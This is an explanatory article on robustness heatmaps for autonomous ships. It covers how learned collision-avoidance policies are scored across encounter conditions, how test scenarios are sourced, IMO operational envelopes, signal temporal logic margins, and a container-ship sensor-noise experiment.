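# Robustness heatmaps for autonomous navigation: showing where a learned collision-avoidance policy is reliable

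## What a robustness heatmap is and where the proposal came from

A robustness heatmap is a chart that divides the conditions a vehicle may meet into cells and colours each cell by how well the vehicle's automatic controller performs there. Engineers could draw one for any vehicle that steers itself around obstacles. The proposal to show these charts to the people who supervise the vehicles comes from shipping. Zhang and Xu (2025) made it in *Explainable AI for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a review of research on making autonomous ships understandable to their operators.

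Suppose an operator in a control room ashore is watching a cargo ship steered by a neural network. Heavy rain is degrading the sensors, and two other ships are approaching from the right. The radar and cameras show all of this, but not whether the network performs well in this combination of conditions or whether its developers ever tried it. The operator should leave the network alone if it steers reliably here, but otherwise take control early, while there is still room to turn. On a robustness heatmap, the current situation would be a point on a coloured grid, and the colour around it would show how well the network has performed in similar conditions.

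Regulators call such a vessel a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses the term for four degrees of autonomy: a crewed ship with automated decision support, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers aboard, a remotely controlled ship without them, and a fully autonomous ship. The IMO's safety code for these vessels took effect on 1 July 2026. It applies to cargo ships and is not mandatory, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*.

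The remote operator is the person ashore who supervises the ship and can take control of it. Zhang and Xu describe a concept in which one operator looks after up to six ships in quiet open water, with about ten minutes per ship each hour. They also report that it is hard to monitor even one ship with current interfaces. While the ship steers itself, the operator's main decision is whether to take over. The review lists the possible errors as taking over needlessly, failing to take over, and taking over at the wrong time.

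Some shipowners want the same knowledge to help decide when a crew can leave the bridge. In June 2026 the classification society ABS, two Korean companies and the navigation firm Avikus agreed to study an ore carrier whose crew could do so only in defined low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage (MarineLink, *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge*, 2026).

### Encounters at sea

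An encounter is one meeting between the controlled vehicle and one or more obstacles or other vehicles. At sea the controlled vessel is the own ship, and a vessel it must avoid is a target ship. Navigators judge an encounter by the closest point of approach (CPA), where the two vessels will be nearest to each other if neither changes course or speed, and by the time left until then (TCPA). If $p$ is the target's position relative to the own ship and $v$ its relative velocity, then

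$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{p \cdot v}{|v|^2}, \qquad \text{distance at CPA} = |p + v \cdot \text{TCPA}|.$$

Suppose a target ship is 4 nautical miles ahead and 0.3 miles to one side, and the two ships are on opposite courses at 10 knots each. They close at 20 knots, so the time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is 12 minutes. They will pass 0.3 miles apart, which is uncomfortably near for large ships.

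How the own ship should respond depends on the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. When two power-driven ships meet head-on, both must turn to starboard (right) so that they pass port to port. When their courses cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and, if it can, avoid passing ahead of the other. An overtaking ship must keep clear of the one it overtakes. The ship that must give way should act early and make a substantial change, while the other should normally hold its course and speed. These duties apply to ships in sight of one another, and a separate rule governs fog. Two encounters with the same CPA and TCPA can therefore require different manoeuvres.

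### How a network learns to avoid collisions

A learned collision-avoidance policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into steering or speed commands. Its developers train it in a simulator by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, rather than writing it by hand.

Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020), in *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy of this kind on a simulated model of a supply ship. At each time step the network receives an observation, a list of numbers that includes readings from simulated rangefinders. It outputs an action, here a forward thrust and a turning force. The simulator moves the ship accordingly and returns a reward, a number that is higher when the ship keeps to its planned path and stays clear of other vessels. One run from start to finish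 is an episode. Over many episodes the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Training therefore maximises the average reward over episodes. If $p(c)$ is the share of training episodes with conditions $c$, and $J(\pi \mid c)$ is the expected reward under those conditions, then $J(\pi) = \sum_c p(c)\,J(\pi \mid c)$. Conditions that occur in one episode in a thousand get a thousandth of the weight, so a policy can fail badly in them and still get nearly the highest average reward available.

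Other conditions never come up in training. Meyer and colleagues assumed a calm sea, with no wind, current or waves. The ship the policy controlled was much smaller than the vessels around it, and they required it to give way in every encounter. A good result in that simulator is no evidence of how the policy would perform in a gale, or when it has to hold course while another ship gives way. Both situations lie outside the policy's training envelope, the range of conditions covered in training.

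### What an average success rate conceals

Developers often report a policy's performance as one figure, such as the percentage of test encounters without a collision. An example from aviation shows how misleading that can be. In *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019) simulated drone traffic over a 10 by 10 kilometre area at five densities and counted near-collisions, in which two aircraft came within 150 metres of each other. One of their avoidance systems looked up its advice in a table computed in advance for pairs of aircraft, and focused on the most threatening intruder when there were several. Another added a correction from a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The table below gives near-collisions per thousand flight hours, and the last column is the unweighted mean of the other five.

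| Take-offs per km² per hour | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No avoidance system | 12.1 | 16.6 | 30.2 | 57.6 | 85.5 | 40.4 |
| Lookup table | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 92.3 | 23.1 |
| Lookup table with learned correction | 3.0 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 17.4 | 7.0 |

On average, the lookup table prevents more than 40 percent of near-collisions. In the densest traffic it prevents none, and the near-collision rate is if anything slightly higher than with no system. Li and colleagues attribute this to excessive dodging. At that density the aircraft flew almost eight times the direct distance and met more traffic on the way. The learned correction helps a great deal, but its near-collision rate also more than triples between the last two densities, which the mean of 7.0 doesn't show.

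The mean also depends on the mix of tests, so adding runs in light traffic would improve it without changing either system. The separate figures don't have this problem, and colouring the five cells of a row would already make a robustness heatmap with a single axis.

### The definition

The vector $c = (c_1, \dots, c_n)$ describes the conditions of an encounter, such as the target ship's speed, its angle of approach, the number of other vessels nearby and the amount of sensor noise. The score $R(c, \pi)$ measures how well policy $\pi$ performs under conditions $c$. It could be the share of simulated encounters that end without a collision, or a robustness margin, which is how far a measured quantity lies on the safe side of a set threshold. For example, if the ship must stay at least 200 metres from any obstacle and its closest distance is 260 metres, the margin is 60 metres. If its closest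 distance is 150 metres, the margin is −50 metres.

A flat chart has room for two conditions, say $c_1$ and $c_2$. Cutting each of them into intervals produces a grid of cells. The colour of cell $B$ then represents a value such as

$$H(B) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(c, \pi) \mid c \in B\right],$$

the average score over the encounters that fall in the cell. A more cautious designer would colour by the minimum, since an average within one cell can hide a failure just as an average over all tests can. The remaining conditions $c_3, \dots, c_n$ have not gone away. Whoever draws the map must hold them at stated values, average over them or take the worst case, and the same policy can produce quite different maps depending on that choice.

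The score depends on $\pi$, so each map applies to only one version of one policy. After developers retrain the network, the old map no longer describes the ship's controller. The operator must also know the current $c$ to find the right cell. The number of nearby ships is easy to determine, but sensor noise is harder because the ship's own equipment has to estimate it.

### Charts that look similar

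Operators and engineers already use several kinds of coloured chart that a reader could take for a robustness heatmap.

A collision-risk map colours the surroundings by danger. Zhang and Xu describe overlays for radar and electronic charts that mark CPA and TCPA in five colours, from no hazard to extreme danger. Hitoshi Yoshioka and Hirotada Hashimoto of Osaka Metropolitan University built a related navigation model that explains its decisions using numerical values of collision risk. Collision risk measures how dangerous the traffic is, not how reliably the policy handles it. A ship on a collision course in clear weather is dangerous, but the policy may have handled that encounter safely in every test. A small boat due to pass at a comfortable distance may look harmless on a risk map even if the policy has tended to turn towards such boats when sensor noise is heavy.

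A map of advice shows which command the policy would give at each position of another vehicle, but finding out whether those commands work requires testing their consequences. Li and colleagues drew several such maps, called policy slices, for an encounter between four aircraft. They fixed all the headings and the positions of two intruders, moved a third intruder across the plane, and coloured each point by the resulting advice, which was either no action or a weak or strong turn to one side. The lookup table alone failed in dense traffic even though it produced larger zones of avoiding action than the corrected systems did, so larger zones did not mean a safer system.

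A saliency map colours the parts of the input that most influenced the network's output, such as the region of a camera image that led to a turn. Some ship policies produce similar information as they run. A conference abstract in OMAE's *AI Driven Autonomous Navigation, Collision Avoidance & Optimization* describes a network with an attention mechanism, which weights each target ship by its importance to the manoeuvre. An operator could see from these weights that the network was disregarding a ship, but the network can still turn too late even when it gives the right ship the most weight.

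### The review by Zhang and Xu

Zhang and Xu published the first version of their review in September 2025. In the abstract, they recommend "actionable figure-of-merit displays", meaning displays that condense performance or danger into a readable quantity. Their two examples are robustness heatmaps and risk bars for CPA and TCPA. They describe these displays, clearer model outputs and better training as "near-term levers for safer MASS operations".

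Zhang and Xu searched four academic databases and found 213 records. Removing duplicates left 115, and they kept 100 studies after reading titles and abstracts, with coverage ending in March 2025. They describe selecting studies by topic, but not grading the strength of the evidence. The review covers sensors, interface design, human error and regulation, so the total of 100 is a poor measure of how much research there is on heatmaps. Zhang and Xu did not build or test a display themselves. They caution that many of the interface ideas they collected are still only concepts or simulations, and that more transparency does not always improve an operator's understanding of the situation.

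The suggestion to show robustness on an operator's screen is better credited to Zhang and Xu's review than to the study they cite for it. In a passage on displays in the body of the review, they say that *Robust Decision-Making for the Reactive Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Ships* (Lee, Theotokatos and Boulougouris, 2024), a simulation study of a container ship, proposed showing robustness as live progress bars or heatmaps on navigation charts. Lee and colleagues did measure robustness, but they report it in tables and line graphs and describe no display for an operator.

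A later version of the review, with a new title and Guedes Soares as third author, keeps the idea in its text but words it more strongly. It describes the container-ship study as having "displayed" robustness in this way, whereas the first version described this only as a proposal. The later version's conclusion lists robustness indicators among the ways to communicate with operators. It also acknowledges that operational data remain scarce and calls for trials at several sites to measure how promptly operators take control.

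Neither version specifies a colour scale, a score or a set of conditions, and the phrase "heatmaps on navigation charts" leaves the axes uncertain. A navigation chart has latitude and longitude as its axes, whereas the measurements behind the proposal vary with sensor noise. A chart overlay can connect the two by colouring each position $x$ by $R(c(x), \pi)$, where $c(x)$ stands for the conditions expected there. A stretch of water would then turn red when the policy handles the expected traffic or weather badly. For the software to look up these scores, someone must first have mapped the policy's performance against the conditions themselves.

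## Choosing the conditions on the axes

Even a simple encounter at sea can vary in ten ways that affect whether a collision-avoidance policy succeeds, but a heatmap has axes for only two of them.

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Bearing of the target ship | Together with its course, this determines which ship must give way |
| Relative course | Ships on opposite courses close much faster than ships on similar ones |
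| Target ship's speed | A fast ship leaves less time to turn |
| Distance at first detection | Late detection also leaves less time |
| Number of other vessels | Turning away from one ship can mean turning towards another |
| Target ship's obedience to the rules | A manoeuvre that is safe if the other ship holds its course may fail if it turns |
| Sensor noise | Errors in measured position and speed become errors in the predicted CPA |
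| Wind | It pushes the ship sideways and changes how well it turns |
| Current | It carries the ship towards rocks and piers, which do not drift with it |
| Sea room | A coast or shallow water can rule out the turn that the COLREGs call for |

The own ship's speed and load also matter, and each extra target ship adds its own bearing, course, speed and detection distance.

Some of these conditions constrain each other. *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers at DNV, a classification society that certifies ships, build a test encounter backwards from the collision. They choose where the own ship will be after some minutes, place the target ship at or near that point at the same moment, and work out where the target must have started. Suppose the own ship is heading north at 10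 knots and the collision is due in 15 minutes, 2.5 nautical miles ahead. A target that also makes 10 knots and bears 45 degrees to starboard must start about 3.5 nautical miles away and steer due west. Once the tester has set the bearing, the speeds and the time, the course and the starting distance follow. If the tester set all of them independently, the ships would never come near each other in most combinations.

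### How fast the cells multiply

Dividing each of the ten conditions into five levels gives $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ cells. At one second per simulated encounter, running each cell once would take 113 days. A trustworthy score needs many runs per cell. Adding a second target ship, with four conditions of its own at five levels each, multiplies the total by 625, to about 6.1 billion cells.

Five levels are also too few for some conditions. Five equal intervals of bearing are each 72 degrees wide, and the second runs from 72 to 144 degrees. A ship approaching from starboard at 80 degrees is crossing, so the own ship must give way, but a ship coming up from 130 degrees is overtaking and must itself keep clear. Under the rules, the boundary between these cases is at 112.5 degrees, inside the interval, so one colour would cover two opposite duties. Placing the cell edges where the duties change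 is better, even if the cells are then unequal in width.

A readable map with two axes at five levels each has 25 cells. Each cell represents 390,625 combinations of the other eight conditions, and the ten conditions give 45 possible pairs of axes.

### Reducing ten conditions to two

Let $a$ and $b$ be the two conditions on the axes, $z$ the other eight, and $R(a, b, z)$ the policy's score. The mapmaker can hold the other conditions at chosen values $z_0$, average over them, or show the worst case:

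$$H_{\text{fixed}} = R(a, b, z_0), \qquad H_{\text{mean}} = \sum_z p(z \mid a, b)\,R(a, b, z), \qquad H_{\text{worst}} = \min_z R(a, b, z).$$

Here $p(z \mid a, b)$ is the share of encounters in the cell that have the other conditions $z$.

A map with fixed values is the easiest to interpret, since every cell describes a definite situation. However, it covers only 25 of the 9,765,625 combinations. A map made for one target ship and a light breeze could be entirely green even if the policy fails whenever there are two ships or a gale. On a ship at sea, software could replace $z_0$ with the present wind, current and traffic and redraw the map as they change. That would suit the operator best, but it requires scoring every combination that might come up, which again means millions of cells.

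An averaged map uses all the tests but can completely hide rare failures. In an invented example, developers simulate 1,000 encounters for the cell that covers ships crossing from starboard in light wind. In 980 of them, the target ship makes less than 25 knots, and the policy avoids it every time. In the other 20, the target is a faster ferry, and every encounter ends in collision. The cell averages 98 percent success, so it is green on a map where green means at least 95 percent. An operator watching a fast ferry approach would need to know that the policy's success rate in those encounters is zero.

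The 98 percent, like the averages for drone traffic, depends on the mix of tests. On a route where fast ferries make up 30 percent of crossing ships, the same policy would succeed 70 percent of the time. If the developers had left ferries out of their simulations, the cell would show 100 percent. An averaged map should therefore list the encounters included in the average.

Colouring by the worst case would turn the cell red, showing that the policy can fail there but not how often or with which ships. An operator who took control every time this colour appeared would do so needlessly 49 times for each time the policy was about to fail. Worst-case maps also get redder as testing goes on, because each new combination can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. Two policies are therefore comparable only if both have undergone the same tests.

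Making target speed an axis would solve the problem, since the cell would split into one at 100 percent and one at zero. The developers would first have to notice that speed was responsible, which they could do by computing the success rate separately for each level of each hidden condition. This takes only 40 averages per cell, but it works less well when failures require two conditions together. Suppose the policy fails only when the target is fast and the current is strong, that 20 percent of encounters have a fast target, and that 10 percent, independently, have a strong current. The cell again averages 98 percent. Success is 90 percent among fast targets and 80 percent in strong currents, and the developers could not tell from either rate that the policy always fails when the two conditions occur together.

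A standard statistic from sensitivity analysis can help with choosing the pair. It measures how much of the variation in the score two conditions account for together:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[R \mid c_i, c_j]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}.$$

If a success counts as 1 and a collision as 0 in the example with ferries and currents, target speed alone accounts for 8 percent of the variance in the score and current alone for 18 percent. Together they account for all of it, so both belong on the axes. A condition that hardly changes the score wastes an axis. Hart and Okhrin (2022), in *Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance*, added random noise to the sensor signals of their trained policy and found only a marginal loss of performance. At those noise levels, a map of that policy would show almost no change of colour along a noise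 axis.

Whether a target ship will obey the rules is also a poor choice of axis, because nobody on shore knows this in advance. It makes more sense to show the worst result across both possibilities, and to fix wind and traffic density, which the autonomous ship can measure, at their current values.

Another way to use fewer axes is to merge several conditions into one quantity. CPA and TCPA already do this for position, course and speed. Hart and Okhrin use a collision-risk measure from earlier work that also accounts for the own vehicle's manoeuvrability. It is the share of 121 combinations of thrust and turning force that lead to a collision when each is held constant for a set time. A map with this share on one axis and the number of threatening obstacles on the other would run from easy encounters to hard ones. Hart and Okhrin used the two measures to make training harder, which greatly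 improved the final policy, but the same measures could also be used for testing.

Merging conditions into a single measure of collision risk also discards information. A ship crossing from port and one crossing from starboard can pose the same risk, but the own ship must hold its course for the first and give way to the second. A policy that handles only one of these cases well would get a middling colour for both. Hart and Okhrin also acknowledge a weakness in the measure, since a real vehicle can change its commands partway through an encounter.

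### Where the test encounters come from

The average in a cell depends on how common each kind of encounter is in the tests, which is determined by the source of the encounters. Some cells may get no encounters.

**Fixed sets.** The oldest set in common use is the Imazu problems, 22 traffic situations that Imazu proposed in 1987, with one to three target ships each. They cover a range of COLREGs duties, and researchers can compare their systems on the same cases because the positions and speeds never change. Pedersen and colleagues also see a drawback in using fixed cases, since a small change in speed, course or position can completely change how an automated system behaves. They also object that in the situations with several ships, all the ships are due to collide at the same point and time, which is unlikely at sea.

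DNV's own set has 55 situations, again with one to three target ships. Pedersen and colleagues chose them using historical traffic, interviews with experienced navigators and an analysis of how the rules interact. The situations cover head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters between power-driven vessels in sight of one another. DNV also publishes *maritime-schema*, an open file format that developers can use to exchange such situations and their results.

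The set is for what Pedersen and colleagues call "pre-screening", a quick check that basic functions work. If a system fails any of the 55 encounters, its developers are supposed to correct the software before another round. The set is a poor basis for a heatmap. Spread over 25 cells, it supplies about two encounters per cell, and the map for any policy that has passed it would be green in every cell. The two ships are also on course to meet exactly in every standard encounter, so the set doesn't test whether a policy avoids unnecessary manoeuvres when the other ship would have passed safely.

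Other fixed sets fill some of the gaps. Nicholas Bonser of the Australian Maritime College proposes a test of 80 simulator scenarios, with separate groups for restricted visibility, coastal waters and complex navigation.

*Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026) describes a simulator-based proof of concept that the Maritime Research Institute Netherlands (MARIN) built to compare collision-avoidance systems for uncrewed surface vessels. Singapore's defence technology agency helped commission it. MARIN chose the scenarios using the judgement of experienced seafarers and ship-tracking data from two sea areas. It scored two systems on safety, compliance with the COLREGs and operational performance. One aim was to find out whether such scores are specific and explainable enough to be useful. A follow-up project is to develop the testbed for certification bodies.

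According to *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software*, a vendor's account of tests there carried by the trade outlet MarineLink in October 2026, Robosys ran its navigation software on the 55 DNV situations as well as dense traffic taken from tracking data, encounters with fishing vessels, near-shore navigation, random encounters and cases written by experts. The article reports that MARIN obtained performance scores but gives none of them, so it is evidence that the software took part but not that it performed well. The headline's "validates" also goes further than the text, which describes the testbed as able to validate systems only "once mature".

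**Sweeps around all angles.** A tester can also move the target ship around the own ship in equal steps, setting it on a collision course each time. Steps of 10 degrees at three target speeds give 108 encounters, spread evenly over a map of bearing against speed. A sweep is good at finding failures near the angles where the own ship's duty changes. Pedersen and colleagues classify an encounter as head-on if the courses are within 5 degrees of exactly opposite, although testers can change this limit. A policy may turn correctly well inside each category but hesitate near the edge, where a fixed set of encounters may have no case. But a sweep gives rare angles the same weight as common ones, and it usually involves only one target ship, which holds its course. Sweeping three target ships at once through 36 bearings each would take 46,656 runs at one speed.

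**Ship-tracking records.** Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the automatic identification system (AIS), and archives of these messages show how traffic moves. In *Developing robust traffic navigation scenarios for autonomous ship testing*, Xin, Liu and colleagues extract encounters from AIS data for complex waters, characterise them and draw a sample for testing. Recorded encounters include, in realistic proportions, difficult groups of vessels that a designer might not think of. Averaging the policy's results over these encounters estimates how well it would perform in that sea area, though not necessarily in another.

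Dangerous encounters are scarce in recorded AIS tracks because most crews act early enough to avoid them. The tracks already include those avoiding turns, and a replayed ship cannot react to the policy. AIS also misses vessels without a working transponder. MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026) makes this point on behalf of two companies that sell sensing and navigation equipment, and adds that radar can miss small targets. Tests built from these tracks are therefore likely to leave out the boats that are hardest to detect.

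Lee, Namgung and Kim (2025), in *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms*, base their scenarios on real collisions, which supply the danger that ordinary traffic lacks. But these are situations that people handled wrongly. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, an automated system may easily handle situations that navigators find hard and fail in ones they find easy.

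DNV's traffic generator produces unlimited variations on a chosen type of encounter. The tester specifies ranges for bearing and relative speed, and the program picks random values within them. The ships are due to meet after 10 to 20 minutes. The program can place the target ship's future position anywhere within a circle around the own ship's future position, so it can generate near misses as well as the exact collisions in the standard set.

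Without such a constraint, random placement produces mostly harmless traffic. A ship 4 miles from a stationary vessel will pass within half a mile only if its course falls in a window about 14 degrees wide. A ship on a random course has a 4 percent chance of doing so, and two ships that threaten the vessel at once are rarer still. Hart and Okhrin similarly criticize random training environments for containing too few high-risk situations. A policy tested this way could get a high average score mainly because few ships were on course to hit it.

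Purely random values also leave clumps and gaps. *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* therefore uses Sobol sequences, which spread points evenly across many dimensions. It then clusters similar encounters so that a few can represent the rest. *Ships traffic encounter scenarios generation using sampling and clustering techniques* (Bolbot, Gkerekos and Theotokatos, 2021) presents an earlier version of this approach. Clustering saves time, but the encounter chosen to represent a group may miss a failure that occurs in only a small part of it. Other methods search automatically for conditions that cause failures, so a plain average of their results would overstate how often the policy fails.

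### The operational envelope

A system's operational envelope is the range of conditions in which it is declared fit to operate. The envelope only separates permitted conditions from the rest, while a heatmap shows how well the policy performs in each. If the envelope were drawn as a line on the heatmap, a red cell inside it would mark conditions in which the policy is allowed to steer but performs badly.

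The IMO's code for autonomous ships sets out what such a declaration should contain. The adopted text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), uses "operational envelope" for the capabilities and limitations of the whole ship, and "operational design domain" for the range in which one system, such as collision avoidance, works as intended. The envelope includes the design domains of all the relevant systems. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version of the code by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

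Under the code, the envelope should state the ship's functions, its operating area, the traffic and communications there, and the environmental limits. It should also state how people and software divide the work in each operating mode. For each system, the design documents should give the conditions for safe operation, such as maximum wind speed and wave height, and the reasonably foreseeable malfunctions. These limits should be based on a risk assessment. The party seeking approval and the flag state's administration agree on the criteria for passing, using the safety expected of a conventional ship as the standard.

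Under the code, each system should also be able to detect whether it is within its design domain, and there should be an alert if a critical system leaves its domain or is about to. The ship can continue with one system outside its domain as long as the ship as a whole stays within its envelope. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state, a predefined condition meant to prevent harm until normal operation can resume. Remote operators must be able to tell when conditions fall outside the envelope.

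The code's provisions on the envelope, alerts and remote operation do not call for a graded map. The form that accompanies a ship's safety certificate has a table with rows for environmental, geographical, operational and other limitations, with space to describe each. The guidance suggests limits on wind, sea state, visibility, water depth, current and traffic, such as no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles "in certain scenarios". A heatmap could have the same kinds of condition on its axes, but the operator learns from these limits only whether the ship is inside them.

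Separate limits can also miss a bad combination. Suppose a builder declares a ship fit for winds up to 25 knots and for up to five ships nearby. The policy may work in 25 knots of wind with one other ship nearby, and in calm weather with five, yet fail with five ships in 25 knots of wind, even though that situation is within both limits. The form would let the builder add a lower traffic limit for strong winds, but the builder would know to add it only after testing the two conditions together. A heatmap of wind against traffic would show the failure as a red corner.

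## The score in each cell, and the container-ship experiment

The meaning of a cell's colour depends on the score used, and a different score can turn different cells red. On a map of wind against traffic, a red corner could mean that the policy caused collisions there, that the ship never hit anything but often passed too close, or that it turned the wrong way under the COLREGs.

### Scores for one encounter

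In an invented encounter, the own ship gives way to a ship crossing from starboard. The simulator records the distance between them once a minute: 1,900, 1,200, 640, 260, 480 and 1,100 metres.

The simplest score is 1 if the ships stay apart and 0 if they collide, so this encounter scores 1. The average score over the runs in a cell is the success rate, and 1 minus the success rate estimates the failure probability. This is easy to understand, and a shipping company can compare it with the accident rate of crewed ships. But a pass at 5 metres scores the same as a pass at 5 kilometres, so the score gives no warning before the first collision.

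*JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of the Singapore Strait, built from ship-tracking records, that counts a collision when the outlines of two hulls overlap. An earlier simulator counted a collision when two vessels came within 555 metres of each other. In one crowded anchorage, about 30 percent of the recorded passages by human crews came within 100 metres of another vessel, measured from centre to centre. None of these passages is a collision by the hull test, but the fixed distance would count them all as collisions.

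The smallest distance during the encounter, here 260 metres, distinguishes narrow escapes from comfortable passes. It should come from the tracks the ships actually followed, because a tester scoring a finished run doesn't need a forecast. The CPA on a navigator's screen is a forecast that assumes constant course and speed. In *Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance*, Hart, Waltz and Okhrin (2023) trained a network to predict curved tracks and gave the resulting CPA estimates to a policy as extra inputs, which halved its collisions in their simulator.

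With a threshold of 200 metres, the robustness margin is 60 metres. A margin of zero is then a natural place for the colour to change, although the choice of 200 metres needs justification.

A COLREGs compliance score measures how well the ship followed the rules, for example as the share of its duties that it fulfilled. If the own ship gave way, made a substantial turn and passed behind the other ship, but acted late, it met three duties out of four and scores 0.75. A ship that acted early but cut across the other's bow would also score 0.75, although that is a much worse mistake than acting late. The rules give no figures for "early" or "substantial", so the tester must supply them. A compliant ship can also pass closer than one that broke the rules. In a head-on meeting, a ship can turn to port against the rules and still pass 900 metres clear, or turn correctly to starboard and pass at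 150 metres.

### Signal temporal logic

Engineers can combine several such requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. A formula joins comparisons, such as "distance above 200 metres", using "and", "or", "not" and time operators such as "always" and "eventually". Each formula has a robustness value $\rho$, which measures how well a recorded run satisfies it. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) gives the standard rules. For a distance $D$ and a threshold $d$,

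$$\rho(D > d,\ t) = D(t) - d.$$

Two conditions joined by "and" take the lower of their values, and two joined by "or" take the higher. "Not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest. The requirement "always keep the distance above $d$" therefore has the value

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le T} \left(D(t) - d\right).$$

For the encounter above and $d = 200$ metres, the six differences are 1,700, 1,000, 440, 60, 280 and 900 metres. The lowest is 60 metres, so in this simple case the robustness value equals the robustness margin.

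A positive value means that the run met the requirement, and a negative value means that the run broke it. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states this as a theorem. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) relates the size of the value to how far the recorded signal could shift before the verdict changed. Here, every distance could have been almost 60 metres shorter and the ship would still have met the requirement.

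The language becomes more useful when there is a second requirement. Suppose the ship must also come back to within 50 metres of its planned path at some point in the last two minutes, and the last two readings put it 120 and 35 metres away. The values are −70 and 15 metres, and "eventually" takes the higher, 15. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives the lower of 60 and 15 metres, so the encounter scores 15 metres. The ship's slow return to its path now determines the cell's colour, even though it passed the other ship at the same distance as before.

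Testers can write a COLREGs duty in the same way, for example "turn at least 30 degrees to starboard within 60 seconds of detecting the crossing ship". If the largest turn in that minute was 22 degrees, the value is −8 degrees. Degrees and metres are not comparable, so combining this value with a margin of 60 metres requires a common scale. Dividing each value by its threshold gives −0.27 and 0.30. The scale affects how deep the red is, but not whether the combined score is positive or negative.

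A minimum also depends on a single moment. A ship that stays 260 metres from another for ten minutes scores the same as one that stays that close for ten seconds. Averaging over time would give them different scores, but a long safe stretch could then hide a brief violation.

### How the choice of score reorders the cells

Two invented cells with 100 encounters each show how much the choice of score matters. In open water, the policy passes at 900 metres in 98 encounters and collides in the other two. In a harbour approach, it passes at 230 metres every time.

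| Score | Open water | Harbour approach | Better cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 2% | 0% | Harbour |
| Mean smallest distance | 882 m | 230 m | Open water |
| Worst margin to 200 m | −200 m | 30 m | Harbour |
| Share of passes closer than 250 m | 2% | 100% | Open water |

An operator would want to know about the two collisions, but the mean distance doesn't show them. The last row shows that raising the limit from 200 to 250 metres is enough to change the harbour cell from entirely safe to entirely unsafe.

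Pham and colleagues tested a policy that imitates recorded ships, together with a safety layer. This program checks each planned movement against a forecast of the neighbouring ships' positions and replaces the movement if the hulls would overlap. They ran the policy and safety layer on 7,600 recorded passages through one anchorage area, first undisturbed, then with a realistic sea current, and then with random errors in the neighbours' observed positions.

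| Condition | Reached destination | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 89.3% | 1.1% |
| Sea current | 71.2% | 1.9% |
| Position noise, standard deviation 10 m | 84.3% | 18.2% |

Fewer ships reached their destination in the current than in the noise, but the noise condition had almost ten times as many collisions. A map coloured by arrivals would lead an operator to worry about the current and trust the policy in the noise.

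### The container-ship experiment

The heatmap proposal refers to a study by Lee and colleagues that uses robustness margins. They wanted to find out how sensor noise affects a policy that steers directly from unfiltered readings. In earlier work on ships, they found studies that assumed perfect sensors or complete knowledge of the obstacles, and others that filtered out the noise to estimate the obstacles' positions.

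The simulated ship is the S-175, a standard container ship design 175 metres long and 25.4 metres wide, travelling at about 20 knots. The propeller turns at a constant rate, so the policy controls only the rudder, which it can turn up to 10 degrees each way. The ship follows a straight path with one stationary obstacle on it, a circle with a 100-metre radius that represents an anchored ship. There is no wind, current or waves. A lidar in the middle of the ship measures distances of up to 1,341 metres, using 41 laser beams spread over 225 degrees.

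Each lidar reading is the true distance plus a random error from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. In each training episode, the simulator picked a variance between 0 and 25 m² (a typical error of up to 5 metres) and placed the obstacle at a random point along the path.

Lee and colleagues trained the policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a form of reinforcement learning that uses two neural networks. The actor chooses the rudder angle, and the critic estimates the future reward. The reward favours staying on the path, moving smoothly, using little rudder and keeping away from the obstacle. They trained two versions of the policy, which differ only in that Policy A receives the current noise variance along with the lidar readings and Policy B does not.

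Two measurements serve as scores. The first is the cross-track error, the ship's sideways distance from its path, when the lidar first detects the obstacle. It should be below 12.7 metres, half the ship's beam, because the ship has no reason to leave its path before then. The second is the smallest distance to the obstacle, which should be above 12.7 metres. After training, Lee and colleagues raised the noise until a policy broke either limit.

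| Noise variance (m²) | A: cross-track error (m) | A: smallest distance (m) | B: cross-track error (m) | B: smallest distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 40.41 | 0.75 | 31.79 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 38.27 | 0.78 | 23.70 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 42.87 | 0.60 | 19.60 |
| 30 | 1.69 | 50.17 | 0.91 | 16.99 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 53.59 | 0.55 | 14.53 |
| 50 | 4.57 | 58.14 | 0.65 | 11.44 |
| 60 | 14.63 | 64.33 | – | – |

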